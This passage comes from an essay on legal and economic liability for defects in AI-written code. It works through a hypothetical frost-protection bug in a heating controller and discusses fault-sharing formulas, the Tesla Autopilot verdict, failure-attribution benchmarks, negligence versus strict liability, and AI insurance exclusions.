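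Someone also has to take the model's share of the blame. The developer is one candidate, because he left the frost rule out of the request and accepted the agent's plan, and the tool's terms treat the agent's actions as the user's own. But then one employee would bear two thirds of the blame for a line he didn't write, which is an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. If the firm takes the model's share instead, it normally answers for the approvers' shares too, as their employer. The firm then bears 100% of the blame, which is simple for the family and makes the division pointless outside the firm.

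Of the candidates, only the tool maker can change how the model behaves. Its duty, if it has one, concerns the agent's general reliability, so its share should depend on what a more careful tool maker would have achieved. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) measures blameworthiness roughly as the probability of the bad outcome after an action minus its probability after a reference action, reduced if the action made the work more efficient. The paper objects that the Shapley value tends to blame whoever contributes most to a task.

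In the firm's review, the agent reversed the comparison in 15% of 200 reruns. By Schölkopf and Jin's method, choosing the agent over another company's model added one percentage point to the risk, while leaving the frost rule out of the developer's request added 14.

That result would favor the tool maker, but the family's lawyer could choose a different reference. An agent that always ran the old and new code side by side might have failed in none of the 200 runs, and the tool maker's decision not to build its agent that way would then account for all 15 points. The two sides would be disputing which agent the tool maker should have sold, not the arithmetic.

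In Schölkopf and Jin's scheme, when an AI makes a wrong decision without asking a human, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the mechanism for flagging doubtful cases. The heating agent guessed the rule when it could have asked the developer, so part of the responsibility would go to whoever designed it to continue without asking. Somebody would still have to bear the AI's share.

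### How much the approver really decided

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's share directly. They argue that the 1/(k+1) formula suits a single past event in which everyone's actions are known, whereas designers need to know how much a human will influence outcomes on average. Their measure uses entropy, which is a number for how unpredictable something is:

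human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome, such as whether a change gets merged, and Y is everything the automated part contributed. H(Z) is how unpredictable the outcome is, and H(Z|Y) is how unpredictable it remains once you know what the automated part contributed. If an approver always follows an AI reviewer's recommendation, H(Z|Y) is 0 and so is the human share. If the approver's decisions are unrelated to the recommendations, the human share is 1.

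Suppose the AI reviewer recommends approving 90% of changes. If the approver follows its recommendation 99% of the time, the human share of responsibility is about 16%. If the approver follows it 95% of the time, the share is about 49%. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. They found that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and concluded that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading.

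This is a useful check on the approver view, because a firm could calculate the share from its own records of recommendations and merges. However, the share measures only the amount of influence, not its quality, so an approver who tossed a coin over every change would score 100%. The model also assumes that the system behaves the same way over time, which is doubtful when the AI changes every few months. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, adds measures for a single past event, including one for how reasonable the human's action was. That last measure is closer to what a court considers in a negligence case.

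### How courts divide a loss

Courts divide fault only among people and organizations, so they don't have to decide who pays a model's share. Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage, normally based on how careless it was and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. These percentages resemble Shapley shares, but the judge or jury reaches them by judging conduct rather than by applying a formula.

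A Miami jury recently divided fault for a crash between a driver and Tesla, which made his car's driver assistance system, Autopilot. In 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone, looked for it on the floor, ran a stop sign and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It gave no percentage to Autopilot. The main claims against Tesla were that it let drivers use the system on unsuitable roads and did not do enough to keep them attentive. Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla was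 expected to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Marquette points out that if McGee had been the one suing, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, whose comparative fault rules bar a claim by anyone who bears more than half the fault. The heating firm could face the same problem if it sued the tool maker for negligence in the United States, since a jury might well think the firm should have tested its own frost protection.

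The amount a victim receives also depends on how the law treats cases with several defendants. Suppose the shopkeeper sues both the firm and the tool maker for his €20,000 of stock, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the firm and 40% on the tool maker.

- Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full €20,000 from either company. If the firm pays, it can bring a contribution claim against the tool maker for €8,000. The EU's product liability directive protects the family in the same way, though the companies' contract may decide who bears the loss in the end.
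- Under several liability, which Florida applies in most negligence cases, the firm owes €12,000 and the tool maker €8,000. If the firm is bankrupt, the shopkeeper loses €12,000.

If he had carelessly left the boxes under a pipe he knew was leaking, the court could assign him 10% of the fault and reduce his compensation to €18,000.

Several liability gives defendants a strong reason to blame someone who isn't in court. McGee had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant in the Tesla trial, but the jury still assigned him two thirds of the fault. If a court under this rule let the heating firm assign two thirds of the fault to the model, the family could collect only about €13,300 of its €40,000, and nobody would owe the rest. This shouldn't happen, because a model isn't a legal person, but the risk is a good reason to insist that anyone who assigns the model a percentage also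 name the person or company that will pay it.

### Whether software can find the responsible step

To divide the fault, people first have to find where the agent's work went wrong, and the log of a session can run to hundreds of pages. Researchers are testing whether software can read the log of a failed run and identify the responsible step, a task they call automated failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When dataset of 184 labeled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each label applies the but-for test and breaks ties by marking the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) reports that the language models in the 2025 study found fewer than 15% of these steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points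 out that always blaming the first step is right 15.9% of the time on the dataset's shorter logs. It also compared ten published results with simple rules of this kind and found that only six were reliably better.

Newer tests vary a lot in what they give the software. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The tool in *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), built for coding agents, starts from the failed test and hides irrelevant output. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included what each agent had been given as well as what it wrote. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 long runs, with a median of 48 steps after the original mistake. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small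 program on labeled failures.

| Test | Failures | Best rate of finding the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Short logs, 9 steps on average | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Longer logs, 29 steps on average | 39.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 102 failed coding runs, 52 steps on average | 55.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 runs with full inputs and outputs | 33.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 long runs | 24.1% |
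| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 runs with planted errors | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 runs that failed on their own | 27.1% |

The 90.9% is much less impressive than it looks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined the same collection of planted errors. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those labels lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. The 27.1% is a better guide to how such a program would do on real failures.

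Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the responsible step. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the best model identified the right agent in 82% of the longer logs. But the heating firm used only one agent, so identifying the agent wouldn't help it much.

The right answer is also less certain than the percentages suggest. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

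Coding may be easier to judge, since a failed test shows that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues' two annotators agreed fairly well, though the study kept only runs with exactly one failing test. The researchers also checked 30 of the labels by correcting the marked step and letting the agent continue from there, and all 30 runs then succeeded. The marked steps were therefore but-for causes of the failures, though other steps in the same runs may have been too.

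Chen and colleagues instead label a later agent as the source of a failure if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Under the Who&When rule, the heating failure would start with the line in the agent's plan that kept the boiler off at 5 °C or below. If Chen and colleagues' rule counted people as checkers, the failure would start with whoever should have caught that line. The choice of rule therefore decides in advance much of what the approvers and the tool maker would argue about in court.

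A tool that picks the wrong step about half the time provides poor evidence against anyone, but it could still save the firm's investigators some reading. They could correct the suggested line in the plan, let the agent continue, and check whether the boiler comes on at 3 °C. A wrong suggestion would waste one rerun.

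## Which liability rule gives the most reason to prevent defects

A court cannot undo the damage from the burst pipes by dividing the fault, so economists who study accident law are more interested in which liability rule would give someone enough reason to test the controller at 3 °C before the next release.

Much of the work on this question starts from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the most important book on tort theory in fifty years. Calabresi wanted the law to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He therefore argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the person or company that could have prevented the accident at the least cost.

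That party is hard to identify. The family could have shut off the water in a minute before leaving, but then every household with a controller would have to do so before every winter trip, and people buy frost protection to avoid that. One engineer at the firm can protect all these households with a half-hour test. The developer could have prevented the mistake with even less effort by typing the frost rule into the request, if he had known that the agent would get it wrong.

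Sharkey favors this approach for AI, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work. The approach makes the "black box" problem less important, because a court only has to ask who could have caught the mistake cheaply.

### When it is careless to skip a review

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbor. He reasoned that skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

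Suppose that reviewing the frost change costs €160, and that the chance of a harmful fault in such a change is 0.5%. Review catches 60% of these faults, and each one that gets through causes a loss of €60,000, which is the family's damage and the shop's together. The expected saving from a review is

0.005 × 0.60 × €60,000 = €180

The expected saving from the review exceeds its €160 cost, so skipping it is careless. If better models cut the chance of a harmful fault to 0.2%, the saving falls to €72 and skipping the review becomes reasonable. The break-even chance is about 0.44%.

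The verdict depends on numbers that courts are unlikely to have. If reviewers catch only 39% of the faults, as participants did in the Singapore experiment, a review saves €117 and the firm may skip it even with the older model. But the firm copies the same update into every controller. If the fault would flood ten houses instead of one, the loss is €600,000, and a review saves €720 even with the better model.

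The formula can also require a cheap precaution when it doesn't require a more familiar one. If a test at 3 °C costs €40 and catches 95% of these faults, it saves €114 with the better model, so skipping it would be careless even though skipping the review isn't. Once somebody has run the test, a review adds little protection against the same kind of fault.

### Who bears the loss that remains

Negligence and strict liability differ mainly in who pays for the accidents that happen even when a firm is careful. The table uses the figures above and assumes that strict liability covers both the family and the shop.

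| Expected cost per change | Older model, 0.5% | Better model, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| What a sensible firm does | Reviews the change | Skips the review |
| Harm that remains | €120 | €120 |
| The firm's cost under negligence | €160 | €0 |
| The firm's cost under strict liability | €280 | €120 |
| Left with the victims under negligence | €120 | €120 |
| Left with the victims under strict liability | €0 | €0 |

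The firm makes the same decision about reviewing under both rules. With the older model under strict liability, a review lowers its total cost from €300 to €280. Under negligence, it pays €160 for the review to avoid owing the whole €300.

The remaining harm is also the same in both columns, because dropping the review cancels the better model's gain. Under negligence, the firm saves €160 on every change, but the family is no safer or better protected than before.

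*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that the rules do have different effects on how much a firm does. In its driving example, a careful driver under negligence doesn't pay for the accidents he still causes, so he has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability he pays for them, so he drives only when the trip is worth the risk.

Releasing software is similar. Suppose a change with the better model is worth €50 to the heating firm and carries €120 of expected harm. Under negligence the firm releases it, and under strict liability it doesn't. This matters more with coding agents, since they make it easy to produce many changes. A court in a negligence case would ask whether the firm handled this change carefully, but probably not whether it needed to release so many.

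Shavell also separates customers from strangers. Customers who correctly judge a product's risk will consider it when deciding whether to buy, so negligence works well enough for them. Strangers never make that decision, so negligence always leads to too much of the risky activity. On this reasoning, strict liability is most clearly justified for harm to the shopkeeper, who never bought a controller. The EU directive does the reverse, letting the family claim under strict liability but requiring the shopkeeper to prove negligence.

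### What happens when the firm pays only part of the loss

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies will check AI work too little whenever they pay for only a fraction of the harm it causes. The EU directive creates a small version of this problem. If the firm had to pay only the family's €40,000, a €160 review would save it €120, so it would skip the review.

The shop's negligence claim changes the result, because skipping the review is careless and the firm owes the shop only if it skips. Reviewing then costs the firm €240 per change on average, including what it still owes the family, and skipping costs €300. But if shopkeepers in this position sue and win less than 40% of the time, the firm saves money by skipping the review.

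A negligence claim also needs evidence of what the firm did. *Acting with AI* (2026), which generally prefers rules based on fault, accepts that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence is genuinely unavailable. It adds that missing evidence isn't neutral if the company being sued controlled the logs. If a court held missing records against the heating firm, the firm would gain much less by not keeping them.

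Juries can also weaken the incentive to prevent defects. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans invented cases of harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault. Of these mock jurors, 36% blamed the AI itself. After the researchers explained that an AI can't legally bear fault, those jurors moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed it, depending on how the researchers counted. When fault moves to the victim, the companies pay less and have less reason to prevent the next accident.

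### Small firms and volunteers

Opponents of strict liability worry most about small suppliers, who have few customers to spread a loss across. If one €40,000 claim could close a careful firm with three employees, some firms that size won't sell useful products at all.

Part of the reply is that a firm that sells less can expect to pay less in damages. A firm with 100 controllers in use will rarely have to pay for a frozen house, whereas a compulsory review process costs much the same for 100 controllers as for 100,000. The danger for the small firm is a single year of unusually large claims, which insurance is meant to cover.

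It is harder to give a supplier enough reason to prevent defects when he can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the lone inventor has only €5,000 to lose. A harmful fault can never cost him more than that, so skipping the review costs him €25 on average, and neither negligence nor strict liability gives him enough reason to spend €160 on it. A law could require him to carry insurance, and an insurer that charged €300 per unreviewed change and €120 per reviewed one would restore the incentive. But he might not find insurance he can afford. Supporters of strict liability would say that he then shouldn't be selling frost protection, which is reasonable for boilers but harsh for most apps.

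Volunteers have even less reason to accept the risk, since they earn nothing from their code. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) argues that strict quality duties would discourage people from contributing. It also warns that many common-law courts won't enforce license disclaimers against gross negligence or fraud. The EU directive's exemption for noncommercial open-source work avoids discouraging volunteers and keeps the incentive to prevent defects with the company that sells the finished product. That company can test the product and has revenue to pay for the tests.

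### Whether tool makers would fix recurring errors

Protecting tool makers from liability creates a different gap. The popular agent from the earlier example makes ten million changes a month, and its reversed comparisons reach customers ten times a month, causing €60,000 of harm each time, or €600,000 a month. Suppose 100,000 of those changes involve a safety limit. Testing each of them for €40 would cost the firms €4 million a month, far more than the harm. If the tool maker could remove 80% of the mistakes with a one-time €1 million effort, the harm prevented would exceed the cost in just over two months. The tool maker is clearly the cheapest cost avoider for mistakes this rare and scattered, but no single customer would pay €1 million to prevent them.

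*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that if several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to do too little to prevent it. It notes that the person who approves an AI's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the layer that caused the error is not.

Tool makers can reply that customers already switch away from bad tools. In Shavell's analysis, sellers take care without any liability if customers know how risky each seller's product is. If customers know only the average risk, a careful seller can't charge more for its care and so has no reason to take it. The heating firm could measure its agent's failure rate by rerunning tasks 200 times, but few firms will do that before choosing a tool.

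*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the same relationship mathematically, with one model provider selling to several competing firms. The provider can invest in making the model safer for everyone, and each firm can invest in making its own version safer. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more than would maximize the industry's profits, but the provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The main analysis assumes the provider isn't liable for accidents. The result is similar when the provider is liable, since it may pass the cost on through higher fees.

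This suggests that tool maker liability might achieve less than its supporters hope. However, the model covers fairly minor errors that more training data can reduce, and it assumes that firms know how much each improvement is worth to them. A firm that can't tell whether a failure came from a reversed safety limit or from bad luck won't pay extra for an agent that makes fewer such errors.

Liability need not cost much either, since €600,000 spread over ten million changes is six cents a change. The bigger worry for a tool maker is a single flaw that its agent repeats in thousands of products at once. Higher liability can also have unintended effects when one company makes a product and others adapt or distribute it, as Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014) argue from the market for medicines in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*.

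Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a middle course, in which the makers of large models are liable for negligence, but courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. Under that doctrine, a victim can win without identifying the defect, by showing that the product failed in a way it normally wouldn't unless it was defective. The doctrine would mainly help when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it, so it might not cover an ordinary coding mistake.

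Tool makers accept some losses by contract. OpenAI promises to cover enterprise customers against claims such as copyright infringement, which gives it a direct financial reason to stop its models from copying protected code. It makes no comparable promise for bugs such as a reversed comparison, so its incentive to prevent them depends on reputation and sales.

### What studies of liability have found

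The theory is much firmer than the evidence. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) brought together reviews of research on whether liability makes people more careful. The evidence was inconclusive in six of the seven areas it covered. For product liability, it had only a 1992 review that drew on two studies and reached no useful conclusion.

The best evidence on whether liability prevents harm comes from medical malpractice. Eight studies looked at how the quality of care changed after lawmakers capped compensation for harm such as pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors careful, care should have got worse. Six studies found no effect, and the other two found that some outcomes improved. Studies of car accidents are split. Where "no-fault" insurance replaced drivers' liability, six studies found between 2% and 15% more fatal accidents and five found no change.

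The exception is company directors. When directors have insurance against lawsuits from shareholders, their companies take more risks, for example by overpaying for acquisitions.

Liability may still prevent defects. Most of the studies measured what happens when liability falls, and the heating firm is in a country where it has just risen. Van Rooij and Brownlee also suspect that the chance of having to pay matters more than the amount. About 2% to 3% of patients harmed by medical negligence file a claim, and about half of those receive money. If shopkeepers sued as rarely, they would fall far short of the 40% success rate that makes the firm's review worthwhile. Burst pipes are easier to notice than medical errors, and an insurer that has paid for the damage has its own reason to sue. Even so, rules that make claims easier to prove, such as the EU's on disclosure, may change behavior more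 than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

Polinsky and Shavell, two of the economists who built the theory, argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that market pressure and safety regulation already make many widely sold products safe, so liability may add little. That argument applies poorly to coding agents, because homeowners can't see which agent wrote their controller's code and no regulator approves agents for such work.

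There is also surprisingly little evidence that liability stifles innovation, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank. Two earlier studies linked greater liability risk to more research, development and patenting, though both measured firms' risk before anyone had sued them.

### Insurers and AI-written code

Insurance can weaken or strengthen all these incentives. If the heating firm pays the same premium whether or not it tests its safety functions, the insurer bears the cost of the firm's carelessness. If the insurer charges less for tested code, the firm has a reason to test. Sharkey hopes that insurers will collect information about AI risks across many customers and turn it into standards. The research on company directors is discouraging, because it found their insurers didn't monitor the companies they covered.

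Many American insurers are considering excluding AI from coverage altogether. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms on which most general liability insurers base their policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the broadest one excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any trained model that can create content, which it defines to include code. Another applies only to products and completed work, as Carrier Management (2026) reported in July.

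If the heating firm were American and its policy had one of these exclusions, the insurer could refuse to pay for the pipes because an AI wrote the comparison. The firm would argue that no AI was running in the house and that ordinary code had failed to turn on the boiler. When Carrier Management reported on the exclusions, there was no leading court decision on them, and Verisk didn't know how many insurers were using them.

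AI risk is hard to insure because insurers have little loss history to price from and, as Lyons points out, AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the second problem the only truly new one. Insurers normally count on their customers' accidents being unrelated, but if many customers use the same model, one flaw can produce claims from all of them at once. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a report by the insurance company AIUC compares this to terrorism, which insurers stopped covering fully after September 11 until governments offered support. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it gains when companies worry about gaps in their existing policies.

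A small market for AI-specific cover is also growing. Leung and colleagues compared 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI risk. Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance declines, while Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's of London market cover false output and wider AI liability. These findings are based on insurers' advertising, and the contracts may cover less. Some British insurers are also writing AI cover explicitly into ordinary business policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

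An insurance exclusion for code written by AI gives a firm a reason to check that code more, but also a reason not to record that it used AI. If two firms release the same reversed comparison, one written by an employee and the other by an agent, only the first is insured, although the second may have tested its code just as well. If the second firm goes bankrupt, the exclusion may leave the family with nobody to pay them. An insurer would encourage the right precaution by requiring an independent test of every safety function, whoever or whatever wrote it.

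### Data that could settle the dispute

EU countries are adopting the new directive at different times, so researchers could compare firms that sell only in Germany, where the law is ready, with similar firms that sell only in a country that is late. They could also compare products for homes with products that only businesses buy, for which the directive changes much less. In each case, they would check whether the firms wrote more independent tests, released fewer changes or left the market, and whether customers suffered fewer harmful faults.

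Harmful faults are rare, so such a study would have to be large. If stricter liability cut them from 0.5% of changes to 0.2%, researchers would need to follow about 6,000 changes in each group to detect the difference reliably. Real rates are probably much lower, so researchers should also count tests of safety functions, which would show a change in behavior sooner. Insurers' claims files could complement the study if they recorded the loss, the checks the firm had made and the tool it had used.

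An independent laboratory could give every new model from the tool makers the same few thousand tasks involving safety limits and publish how often each model gets a limit wrong. If the error rates fell quickly without any liability, competition would be giving makers enough reason to prevent defects. If the same mistakes persisted from one version to the next while the makers' terms left customers to pay for them, the case for requiring the makers to pay a share would be much stronger.
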